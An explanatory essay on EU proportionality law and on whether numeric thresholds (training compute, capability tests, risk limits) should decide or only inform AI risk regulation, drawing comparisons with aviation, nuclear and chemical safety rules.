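# Numeric thresholds and judgement in deciding whether AI risk measures are proportionate

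## What proportionality requires and which numbers are used to judge it

Proportionality is the requirement that a measure be suitable for its aim, necessary, and not excessive in its burden. It is a general principle of European Union (EU) law that binds EU institutions, and national governments when they act in a field EU law covers. For artificial intelligence (AI), it affects how much testing a regulator can demand of a company, which safeguards it can insist on, and when it can restrict a model altogether. AI companies that write their own safety rules face much the same problem, but courts usually don't review their decisions.

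Regulators and companies both help themselves judge proportionality by using numbers such as the amount of computation used to train a model, its score on a test of dangerous skills, and the estimated probability that it will contribute to a disaster. People disagree about whether such a number should settle the question or be one consideration in a judgement.

### The three steps

Belgian law once required margarine to come in cube-shaped packs, so that shoppers would not mistake it for butter. A producer, Walter Rau, challenged the rule, and in 1982 the EU's Court of Justice found it unlawful. The European Commission's *Guide on Articles 34-36 of the Treaty* (2021) cites the case as an example of an unnecessarily restrictive measure.

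The first step of the test is suitability, which requires the measure to contribute to a legitimate aim. Preventing confusion between margarine and butter is such an aim, and a distinctive pack plausibly serves it. The second step is necessity, which requires that no less restrictive measure would work equally well. The Belgian rule failed this step, which was enough to decide the case, because a clear label would have protected shoppers just as effectively and let foreign producers keep their usual packaging. If labels had been useless, the Court could have gone on to the last step, balancing, and weighed the benefit of fewer mistaken purchases against the cost to every foreign producer of a separate packing line for Belgium.

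Lawyers word the balancing step in different ways, which matters in close cases. *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, requires that the benefit of a measure exceed the harm it causes. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the burden not clearly outweigh the benefit. A measure whose burdens and benefits are about equal is therefore unlawful under the first wording but passes under the second.

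None of the three steps contains a number. The European Commission's *Practical guide on how to fill in field 9* is written for governments that notify the Commission of draft technical rules. It sets out a grid of questions: what the risk is, which less restrictive alternatives the government considered and why it rejected them, and whether the restrictions are proportionate to the seriousness and probability of the risk. The government has to support its answers with evidence, which can include statistics and measurements as well as expert opinion. But the guide gives no figure at which a burden becomes excessive. Instead, the more a measure harms a fundamental freedom, the more important the public interest behind it must be.

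### Two questions that share a word

"Proportionate" is used in two different arguments about AI. One is about whether the burden on a provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, fits the size of the risk. For example, the EU might oblige a provider to spend months testing whether a model could help hackers. Mougan and colleagues apply the three steps to this first problem. The other argument is about whether an AI system's effect on people fits the aim of using it. For example, a police force might scan every face in a railway station, intruding on thousands of travellers, to find one suspect. Even if the face-scanning system passes every test that its provider could fairly be asked to run, using it in the station can still be an unjustified interference with privacy.

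Both arguments have long histories. The legal scholars Young and de Búrca, in *Proportionality*, describe research on seventeenth-century English cases in which courts checked whether levies and other burdens were "proportionable". Early in the twentieth century, French administrative judges developed a similar idea to limit how far the police could restrict civil liberties in the name of public order.

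EU judges still treat the two differently. According to the analysis that Young and de Búrca summarise, the Court of Justice strikes down policy choices and complex technical assessments only when they are manifestly disproportionate, but compensates by closely examining the reasons and evidence behind them. It is stricter where a measure restricts human rights. It often decides cases without reaching the balancing step. If the regulator had documented its reasons, a provider challenging a testing duty as too expensive would therefore probably have a harder time in court than a traveller challenging the scanning.

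Most numeric thresholds for AI concern the burdens on providers. Mahler (2022), in *Between risk management and proportionality*, made this point about the first draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The draft sorted AI systems into levels of risk and attached stricter duties to the higher levels. Its definition of AI was so broad that uniform duties would have fallen on many harmless products, and Mahler concluded that the levels served mainly to prevent overregulation and less to manage risk.

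### Risk, and three places to draw a line

Risk, in this field, is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Both are needed because many people would tolerate a 1-in-100 chance of ten deaths but refuse a 1-in-100,000 chance of ten thousand deaths, even though each averages a tenth of a death. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that regulators who limit fatal accidents more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single average. It also separates three kinds of threshold for the most capable AI models, and the differences between them explain much of the later disagreement.

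A compute threshold is a limit stated in the number of operations used to train a model. The AI Act sets it at 10^25. Under the Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), general-purpose models above this threshold "are presumed" to carry systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm that spreads through the many products built on one model. Compute is an attractive measure because developers can forecast it before training begins and count it fairly easily afterwards. It is relevant to risk only because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage.

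The biology model ESM3 illustrates how loose that chain is. Its developer trained it with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU figure. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it still belongs in the regulated class, partly because the Act's list of criteria mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. If the argument is right, a regulator who looked only at compute would miss the model.

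A capability threshold is a limit stated in terms of what a model can do, such as give a novice workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Developers look for such abilities with model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations are harder than counting operations, since somebody has to design the tasks and decide what counts as success, but they measure something that could contribute to an attack. They still don't measure harm, which, as Koessler and colleagues point out, also depends on how many malicious people there are, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. The same model is less dangerous where few such people can get access to it.

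A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a template in which a model must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. Of the three kinds of threshold, this is the closest to what the public cares about, but it is by far the hardest to check. An estimate has to cover every step between the model and the damage, including the behaviour of criminals, which is hard to survey.

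Choosing values for X and Y is a separate difficulty. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that no major framework for AI regulation has yet specified what "acceptable risk" means in measurable terms. Older industries have, but their figures differ widely. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the annual likelihood that regulators accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. Part of this gap may reflect different activities with different benefits, but a factor of 100,000 between figures that people had to choose is hard to attribute to engineering alone.

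The strictness of a figure also depends on what it covers. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). The regulator later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, although the figure in the rule more than tripled. An AI threshold would likewise need to state the period and the harms it covers, and include a rule for how much of the damage to attribute to the model.

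### Numbers, ranges and words

Assessors can rate likelihood and severity on three types of scale. A quantitative scale uses exact values, such as a 2% probability or 500 deaths. A semi-quantitative scale uses bands of values, such as 1–5% or 10,000–100,000 deaths. A qualitative scale uses words, such as "unlikely" or "severe". Bands and words are suitable when nobody can defend an exact estimate, but they hide disagreement. For example, two officials can both write "unlikely" when one means 1% and the other means 20%.

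How exact a criterion is and how much force it has are separate choices, so a qualitative criterion can be rigid and a quantitative one flexible. A company can treat "release only if the risk is low" as an absolute condition, even though it contains no figure. It can also report a probability to three decimal places in one line of a long memo, then recommend the opposite of what that figure suggests.

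### Letting a number decide, or only inform

Crossing a decisive threshold is enough alone to settle the outcome. An input is a metric that is only one consideration in a judgement. A rebuttable presumption falls between the two. It is a legal rule under which a number settles the matter unless the affected party shows otherwise.

In an invented example, a regulator worried about cyberattacks tests AI models on hacking tasks, marked out of 100. The limit is 50, and a model that scores above it needs a six-month independent security audit before release. A model called Tern scores 52.

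If the limit alone decides, Tern's release is delayed by six months, even though repeat runs of the test gave scores from 48 to 55 and the developer meant to offer Tern only to a few dozen vetted security firms. With a score of 49, Tern would have gone on sale at once, even if the testers had seen it do something alarming that the test did not measure.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the audit is the default, but the developer may argue against it. Suppose the developer shows that a batch of the test questions had leaked into Tern's training data, and that the score drops to 41 on fresh questions. The regulator waives the audit only if it finds this evidence convincing, because the burden of proof lies with the developer. The AI Act's compute threshold works the same way. A provider whose model exceeds it may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, according to the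 Act's text as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

If the score of 52 is treated as an input, the regulator weighs it alongside the spread between runs, the vetting of customers, the testers' observations, and the consequences of a six-month delay. The regulator might order the full audit, a shorter one, or none. A score of 49 would have led to much the same discussion. But the developer can no longer know the decision beforehand, and the public can no longer easily tell whether the regulator gave in to pressure.

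The three-step test's balancing of burden against benefit still happens when a threshold is decisive, but it happens once, when somebody picks the number 50, and the result applies to every later model. If the threshold is instead an input to the judgement, somebody has to do the balancing separately for Tern.

Real systems mix these roles, and a threshold can settle a small decision while leaving the final one open. Koessler and colleagues would use compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but not to determine whether a release goes ahead. They also suggest that a company whose risk estimate crosses a limit might have to notify its board or run more evaluations.

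British nuclear regulation treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Many hazardous industries follow the same rule, and applying it requires judgement about what is proportionate.

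On AI, four views compete over how much of the work numbers should do.

One view is that proportionality should be judged against a numeric threshold. Its supporters want the limit fixed in advance, so that companies know what they must meet and cannot talk themselves into accepting a risk once a model is ready for release.

Others hold that people should make the decision, informed by numbers. They think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable, and the circumstances of different models too varied, for one number to determine the decision.

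A more critical view is that numeric targets themselves cause harm. When a score determines whether a model is released, developers have reason to focus on the score, and they end up meeting the letter of the requirement without serving its purpose.

Finally, some people care more about whether a criterion is formal and outsiders can check its use than about whether it is numeric. They want regulators and companies to write down their criteria before a case arises and record how they apply them, because unrecorded discretion leaves room for arbitrary decisions.

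## The case for letting a numeric threshold decide

Supporters of decisive thresholds for AI often point to industries that already have numeric limits. Aviation regulators set in advance how often a catastrophic failure may happen, and engineers design to meet that figure rather than negotiating a new one for each aircraft. If AI developers worked the same way, they would know before training a model how much risk was too much.

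### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The US aviation limit of one in a billion applies to each hour of flight. A fleet that flew ten million hours a year and only just met the limit would have, on average, one catastrophic failure of a given kind per century. The British nuclear limits apply to each year of a plant's operation. Someone who lived next to a plant for fifty years would have a 0.5% chance of dying because of it at the upper figure of 1 in 10,000, and a 0.005% chance at the lower figure of 1 in a million.

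Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period for AI risk thresholds might suit companies' yearly business cycle, but they point out that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. A limit on the harm expected within a year of release would leave out the harm from such a weapon.

The British limits are less binding than the word "unacceptable" suggests. According to *The new safety assessment principles*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, the nuclear inspectorate turned its upper limits into "levels", which an operator may exceed if it can make an extremely robust case that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Only limits set in law remain absolute.

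The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), by researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, gives numeric limits a larger role. It proposes that carrying natural gas by rail be unacceptable if a shipment exposes any member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 5 in 100,000, and acceptable if the risk is below 3 in 10 million. The regulator would have discretion between the two figures, except near places such as schools and hospitals, where any risk above the lower figure would be unacceptable.

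The Sandia researchers see two advantages in fixing both ends of the scale. Low-risk projects avoid requirements they don't need, and applicants can tell which projects are too dangerous to be worth submitting. The first advantage matters for proportionality because a numeric threshold can protect companies from excessive burdens as well as protecting the public.

### Five arguments for a limit on risk

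Koessler and colleagues collect five arguments for using risk thresholds in AI. The first is that a company may accept more risk than the public would, because it keeps the revenue from a model it releases while strangers bear most of the damage if criminals misuse it. A limit stated in deaths or economic damage applies to the harm itself, while limits on training compute or test scores address the problem only indirectly and can restrict a harmless model.

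A numeric risk threshold also lets a company compare very different dangers. Suppose one team's limit on a model's biology skills would allow one expected death a year, while another team's limit on its hacking skills would allow a hundred. The company could save more lives by moving some of its safety budget from biology to hacking, but test scores alone wouldn't show this. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get the same benefit without a threshold, by estimating both risks and spending accordingly.

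However, an estimate alone doesn't oblige anyone to act. A company's staff might estimate that a release would raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack by two percentage points, and its managers might release the model anyway. If the company has a limit of one percentage point, the managers have to add safeguards and repeat the estimate before releasing it.

Once a model is finished and its launch is close, a company has strong incentives to conclude that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It can't easily reach that conclusion if it set the limit before it knew the estimate, although it may then be tempted to make the estimate come out low.

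This protection can be fragile. A draft safety framework from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the final framework, published in August, didn't include those thresholds. This sequence doesn't prove why xAI dropped them. But a company that can delete its own limit can still find reasons to exceed it, so this argument is much stronger for limits that somebody else controls.

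The last argument is that a risk threshold leaves companies free to choose their safeguards. To get below the limit, a developer might filter dangerous requests, vet its customers, or keep hazardous material out of the training data. A regulator that prescribed a particular filter could find it obsolete a year later. Choosing their own safeguards also lets companies look for the least burdensome ones that work, which helps with the necessity step of the proportionality test. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives operators similar freedom by requiring each to justify its activities in a safety case without prescribing how to run the plant. This approach would create a lot of work for an AI regulator, which would have to check each company's risk estimates case by case and might need to produce its own.

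The arguments about acting on estimates and about motivated reasoning require the number to be decisive. If managers may weigh a breached limit against a competitor's launch date, they can talk themselves into the release. The other benefits, attention to the right harms and consistent spending, need only good estimates.

Koessler and colleagues still think risk thresholds should inform decisions rather than determine them, mainly because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mostly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. They also accept that a company might keep a capability threshold even when the estimated risk is too high, because the capability brings large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role as estimates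 improve.

### Thresholds that outsiders cannot compare

A newer argument concerns differences between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how the leading developers word their limits. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on the outcome, and a model reaches it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. The same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Outsiders also struggle to check whether a model has crossed either threshold, because the companies often rely on private tests.

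In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that companies' cyber thresholds rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant" and generally contain no probabilities. One of the few thresholds with a figure came from the start-up Magic, which counted a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs as critical. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds so that people can see when a model is getting close to one. But they also criticise strict yes-or-no cut-offs, so they are not asking for a number to settle the decision by itself.

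Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom. If nobody can compare thresholds, a company can release models faster and with weaker safeguards while claiming to be about as careful as its rivals. Its rivals then face pressure to do the same.

Some companies' rules take their competitors' behaviour into account. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allows the company to justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Under rules like these, one company's lower standards become part of how other companies judge their own safeguards and releases.

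It is harder to show that a race is already happening. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that became vaguer. For example, an earlier Google DeepMind framework illustrated its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. The next version mentioned only "historical rates". But they caution that when a company doesn't explain a change, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or is backing away from a promise.

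A developer that voluntarily binds itself to a fixed number may lose out to competitors that don't. To prevent a race, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies and a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Any company could still set a stricter limit.

A shared measurement would make companies comparable even if the number were only one input to the decision, since two developers could weigh their estimates differently but still publish them in the same units. But it would stop the race only if crossing the minimum had consequences, and Anterola and colleagues accept that this requires an oversight body with powers to audit and enforce.

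For cyber risk, they estimate expected harm, but they use illustrative values and say that the calculation does not determine release decisions. For biological risk, they found too little evidence to defend any number. The only threshold they consider ready to use is for the automation of AI research, and they base it on the speed of AI progress, not on harm.

### What companies have put in writing

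Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

Under the grading criteria, a company should have something close to a decisive threshold. It should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability combined with a severity. It should then choose measurable signs of danger and pair each with a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around a model's restrictions. If a model shows one of these signs and the safeguards fall short of the matching standard, the company should pause development or deployment.

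Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and none stated that risk as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for instance, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a threshold of more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, also without a probability. No company documented how it had arrived at its tolerance.

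These scores measure written frameworks, so a company with careful staff but a short framework would score badly, and a company could score well with a precise limit that is far too high. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned it first place.

The differences between topics are more informative than the ranking. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best competitor's practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance, which covers matters such as audits and board oversight, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas good methods for quantifying AI risk may not exist yet. If so, some of the low scores are due more to missing methods than to unwillingness, and a regulator that demanded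 a probability now might get an unreliable one.

### Choosing an acceptable level of risk

One objection would apply even if the estimates were perfect. To set a limit, people have to agree on how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations, and how cautious to be when they know little, and they probably never will.

Older industries give this objection some support. The Federal Railroad Administration survey collected official limits on how often accidents may kill many people at once. The table gives the yearly frequency, calculated from the survey's formulas, above which regulators consider accidents with 1,000 or more deaths unacceptable.

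| Place | What the limit covers | Unacceptable above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Communities near routes for dangerous goods | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hong Kong | A hazardous installation | 1 in a million |
| Belgium | A hazardous installation | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands | A fixed site | 1 in a billion |
| Switzerland | A fixed site, or 100 metres of road tunnel | 1 in a billion |

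The British and Swiss limits differ by a factor of 100,000, but this exaggerates the disagreement, because a community near a long route is exposed to more traffic than a short stretch of tunnel contains. The gap between the levels that regulators call acceptable is also exaggerated. Koessler and colleagues put the British level at one in a million, but the survey's formula gives one in ten million, which is somewhat closer to the Swiss level of one in a hundred billion.

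Differences in units don't explain everything. Hong Kong and the Netherlands both set limits for single sites, but their limits still differ by a factor of 1,000. Part of this gap comes from different judgements about how much worse one large accident is than several small ones. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer in Hong Kong and a hundred times rarer in the Netherlands. No measurement could show which rule is right, and the Sandia researchers say that the acceptability of a risk is a subjective judgement. An AI regulator that copied a limit from another industry would also be copying the judgement behind it.

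Supporters of thresholds reply that companies already choose to accept some level of risk when they release a model, whether or not anyone writes it down. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's instructions. Stelling and colleagues say that without a stated limit, the accepted level is implicit in the company's choice of safeguards, where outsiders can hardly examine it. A stated limit would also make it obvious when the company relaxed its standards.

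The reply makes a convincing case for writing a number down, because people who disagree about the right level can at least argue about a published figure, as they can with the limits in the table. It is a weaker argument for making the number decisive, because companies' implicit choices may vary for good reasons. For example, one model may promise much larger medical benefits than another, and a single fixed limit would ignore the difference.

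The reply also doesn't settle who should choose the threshold. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to do so, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done it for reactor accidents. In 1983 it decided that these accidents should add no more than 0.1% to people's existing risk of sudden accidental death. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit became 5 in 10 million. The Commission also compared nuclear power with coal, the main alternative for generating electricity. An AI regulator could also start from everyday risks, but it would find it harder to make a comparison like the one with coal, because no other industry offers clearly similar benefits.

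## The case for using numbers as evidence for a judgement

A regulator that cannot yet defend a limit on AI risk still has to decide how much testing to demand. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. In February 2026, Mougan and colleagues asked in *Science* how much evaluation a regulator can justify requiring. They want measurements to narrow the choice but think a person has to make it.

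The paper followed a workshop that the EU's AI Office held in April 2025, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). The AI Office supervises these models for the Commission, and half of the paper's 22 authors work there or at the Commission's research centre. They write in a personal capacity, but the paper gives some idea of how officials who may one day choose the tests think about the job. It also defends discretion that their employer would exercise, which is a reason to check how much their method would limit that discretion.

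### Deciding how much testing to demand

A test passes the suitability step if it reveals enough about a particular risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria for judging this.

A test should be realistic. A hacking test, for example, should include the noisy inputs and incomplete information that real attackers face. A test should also be sensitive enough to register changes in ability, which it can't do if every model gets nearly full marks or nearly none. It should be specific, measuring skills that matter in an actual attack and not just general programming ability. And it should be rigorous, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to and gives reliable results. A test can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, so the regulator has to decide case by case, with advice from scientists, how much is enough.

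The burden of a test has two parts, its intrusiveness and the resources it uses. A test may need access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupt a service that people are using. It also takes work to build, and computing power, time and staff to run.

The necessity step compares tests by how much they reveal and how much burden they impose. Suppose a regulator could score four hacking tests from 0 to 100 on how much each reveals.

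| Test | Information | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | €10,000 |
| B | 60 | €50,000 |
| C | 55 | €80,000 |
| D | 90 | €400,000 |

The regulator cannot demand C, because B reveals more and costs less. A, B and D all pass, because for each of them no cheaper test reveals as much. These three form a Pareto frontier, meaning that the regulator can get more information only by imposing a greater burden. The necessity step removes wasteful tests, but it doesn't determine whether the regulator should demand the €10,000 test or the €400,000 one.

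A single rating can also hide differences between the qualities it combines. Suppose B's 60 is the average of 80 for realism and 40 for rigour, while C's 55 is the average of 40 for realism and 70 for rigour. A regulator that distrusted unreliable results could argue that C reveals something B doesn't, and C would be back on the frontier.

Mougan and colleagues write that comparing tests "cannot rely on a single metric or binary notion of effectiveness". They call for a set of metrics, each covering a different dimension, along with the uncertainty in each measurement. If the evidence is still incomplete or ambiguous, somebody has to make a normative judgement about whether the remaining differences matter for this risk, this model and this context. That judgement has legal consequences because, if C's extra rigour is negligible, the two tests are equally effective and the regulator may demand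 only the cheaper one.

Balancing means choosing a point on the frontier. The regulator should consider the latest estimate of the model's risk and its own confidence in that estimate. If there is no estimate yet, it can use early signs such as the training data or a plan to release the model openly. Burden depends on who bears it, so a test that a large company would hardly notice could be excessive for a small one. However, a company has less reason to complain about constraints it created itself, such as a launch date it chose to announce.

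### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues try the method on one scenario, in which a malicious person uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests, all of which have a model work through tasks step by step in a controlled environment. None covers every kind of cyberattack, and all three leave out attempts to break encryption, for instance. A test can still be suitable if it is specific and realistic enough for the scenario.

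HonestCyberEval is the cheapest of these tests to run. It directs the model to the sections of code where the testers have planted flaws. Real attackers don't get this help, so a model's success is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't exploit a flaw when it knows where to look is unlikely to find one in an unfamiliar program.

BountyBench more closely matches the conditions in which security experts work than HonestCyberEval does. Its wider range of tasks can distinguish between models that would score alike on HonestCyberEval, and evaluators can see at what stage a model fails. But testers have to set up and coordinate several systems and pay for more computation.

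CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of vulnerabilities. It is highly realistic, and its results are statistically more reliable because it has more instances of the same task. It also appears to be the most expensive of the three.

Each test is the cheapest way to reach some level of effectiveness, so all three pass the necessity step. For the balancing step, Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and move to BountyBench or CyberGym only if there are signs of higher risk. Testing would continue until the evaluators were confident enough in their estimate. This approach also fits the precautionary principle of EU law, which lets a regulator act against a serious danger before the science is certain.

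Starting with a cheap test saves the most money on weak models. A very capable model will probably pass it, and its developer will then have to pay for the harder tests as well. Testers may also stop too early if a model fails only because they gave it poor tools or instructions. Mougan and colleagues accept a failure as reassuring only when it is convincing and unambiguous, and somebody again has to judge whether it is.

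The example ends before anyone chooses a test. Mougan and colleagues say that the right balance depends on all the evidence and context, and that choosing it takes a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". They give no prices for the three tests and no scores for the information each provides, so two regulators could follow the method faithfully and demand very different amounts of work. They say further research is needed on the minimum value a suitable test must have and on when two tests are equally effective. They argue convincingly against relying on one metric, but offer much less help with making the judgement that replaces it.

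### Thresholds that trigger a closer look

The same approach can apply to the decision to release a model. Koessler and colleagues, who think risk thresholds should only inform such decisions, give several reasons to distrust estimates of AI risk. There have been few incidents to learn from, so assessors depend on modelling and expert judgement. Relevant knowledge is also scattered. Companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers and weak points in society.

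Suppose a company sets a limit of 1% on the yearly chance that its model contributes to a major attack. Its assessors estimate 0.8%, but they consider anything from 0.1% to 4% plausible. The model passes under a strict rule, although the true risk could be four times the limit.

The milder consequences that Koessler and colleagues suggest, such as notifying the board or running more evaluations, can vary in strength. The company might have to notify a regulator instead of the board, and whoever is notified might be able to veto the release or have to approve it first. Outside evaluators might have to take part in the extra evaluations.

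A false alarm would then mean a meeting or some weeks of testing instead of a cancelled product, so the company could set the trigger much lower. With a trigger of 0.3%, the estimate of 0.8% would lead to more tests. This is an advantage of using numbers as evidence, since people are likely to press much harder for a lenient threshold when it can stop a product.

How much protection a threshold gives depends on what happens after it is crossed. A board that only has to be told about a risk can approve the release the same day, while a regulator that has to give permission can demand changes first. Both arrangements fit the recommendation that thresholds should inform decisions and not determine them, but the second is nearly as strict as a ban that allows exceptions.

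### Two numeric lines with a judgement between them

A company can also set several thresholds, each with a different consequence. The two British nuclear limits work this way, and the test of gross disproportion applies between them. Safety specialists call the principle behind that test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The idea of gross disproportion comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about the roof of a mine road. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes the Court of Appeal's definition. The mine owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and must avert the risk unless they can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to it.

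A hypothetical chemical company could install a safety barrier for £2.4 million. The barrier would save £400,000 in repairs, leaving a net cost of £2 million, and would prevent half a death on average over its lifetime. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million. An ordinary cost–benefit analysis would reject the barrier because its net cost is twice its benefit. HSE's guidance on cost–benefit analysis requires the company to install it unless a ratio of two to one is grossly disproportionate.

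Whether the disproportion is gross is a matter of judgement. According to an HSE circular reproduced by UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, HSE always requires the disproportion to be gross but does not define the word. HSE also acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what ALARP requires. Some practitioners demand a higher ratio as the risk rises, so the chemical company might be excused near the lower line but not near the upper one.

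The thresholds are also flexible outside the nuclear industry. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) uses the same figures for the public and adds an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers. HSE describes these figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

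Gas safety shows why HSE doesn't decide by numbers alone. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, which is below even the lower threshold of 1 in a million. But that average didn't show that some of the deaths happened because landlords had skipped simple safety checks to save money, often putting young tenants in danger. HSE took enforcement action against such landlords and publicised the need for annual checks.

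HSE relies more on the numbers when it advises on new housing near chemical plants. For most housing, it advises against a significant development if a hypothetical resident's yearly risk of death is above 10 in a million, and raises no safety objection if it is below 1 in a million. Between those figures, it looks more closely at the size of the development, how vulnerable the residents are and how long they would be exposed. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses is fairly cheap, so an overcautious decision does less damage than it would at an existing plant.

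An AI regulator could copy this structure, but it would find the middle zone harder to manage than HSE does. HSE starts by expecting companies to follow authoritative good practice, whatever the risk estimate, and in its experience this is usually enough. That practice comes from the law, official codes and standards bodies. AI regulators have a much shorter record of what works, so they would have to rely more on weighing costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues note that critics already complain that ALARP is vague and can lead to harmful risk aversion.

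### How the US nuclear regulator uses its safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numeric goals and then spent years limiting their role. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended quantitative goals soon after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. The committee accepted that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, and it wanted the numbers as yardsticks for that judgement.

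The Commission adopted its goals, including the 0.1% limit on added accident risk, in 1983. During a two-year trial, it did not use them in licensing decisions. Under the final policy of 1986, information developed from the goals could be "one factor" in a licensing decision but not its sole basis.

In 1990, the Commission considered a sample of plants whose estimated risks were lower than its health objectives required. It could have made the objectives licensing requirements with little trouble for those plants, but it declined because the estimates were still too uncertain.

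The NRC uses its safety goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough and to screen new ones. If staff want existing reactors to add a safety feature, they estimate how much it would reduce the chance of severe damage to the reactor core. A reduction of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly counts as substantial. Staff then work out whether the improvement justifies the cost. They consider containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping, separately. A senior official can decide that the screening criteria don't apply. The legal minimum of "adequate protection" still applies, and the NRC assesses it case by case.

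This caution seems wise given what happened to one figure in the 1986 policy, which proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. NRC staff tried to define "large release" so that the figure would stand in for the health objectives. By 1993 they had found that any definition would make the figure several orders of magnitude stricter than those objectives, and they gave up. If the figure had been decisive, operators might have had to meet a standard that the Commission never meant to set. A capability threshold for AI stands in for risk, so it could also be too strict, or too lenient.

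In 1983 the NRC excluded sabotage from the goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and it said that it would do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. This makes nuclear power a weaker precedent for AI, because many of the dangers that worry AI regulators involve deliberate misuse, which is more like sabotage than equipment failure. An AI regulator should be wary of estimates that depend on what terrorists plan to do.

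People may let a number settle a decision even when it was offered only as evidence. In 1986, the advisory committee worried that cost-benefit analysis would become "a major factor, if not the major factor" in safety decisions. Readers of a memo can easily give a precise figure more weight than a paragraph about what the figure omits.

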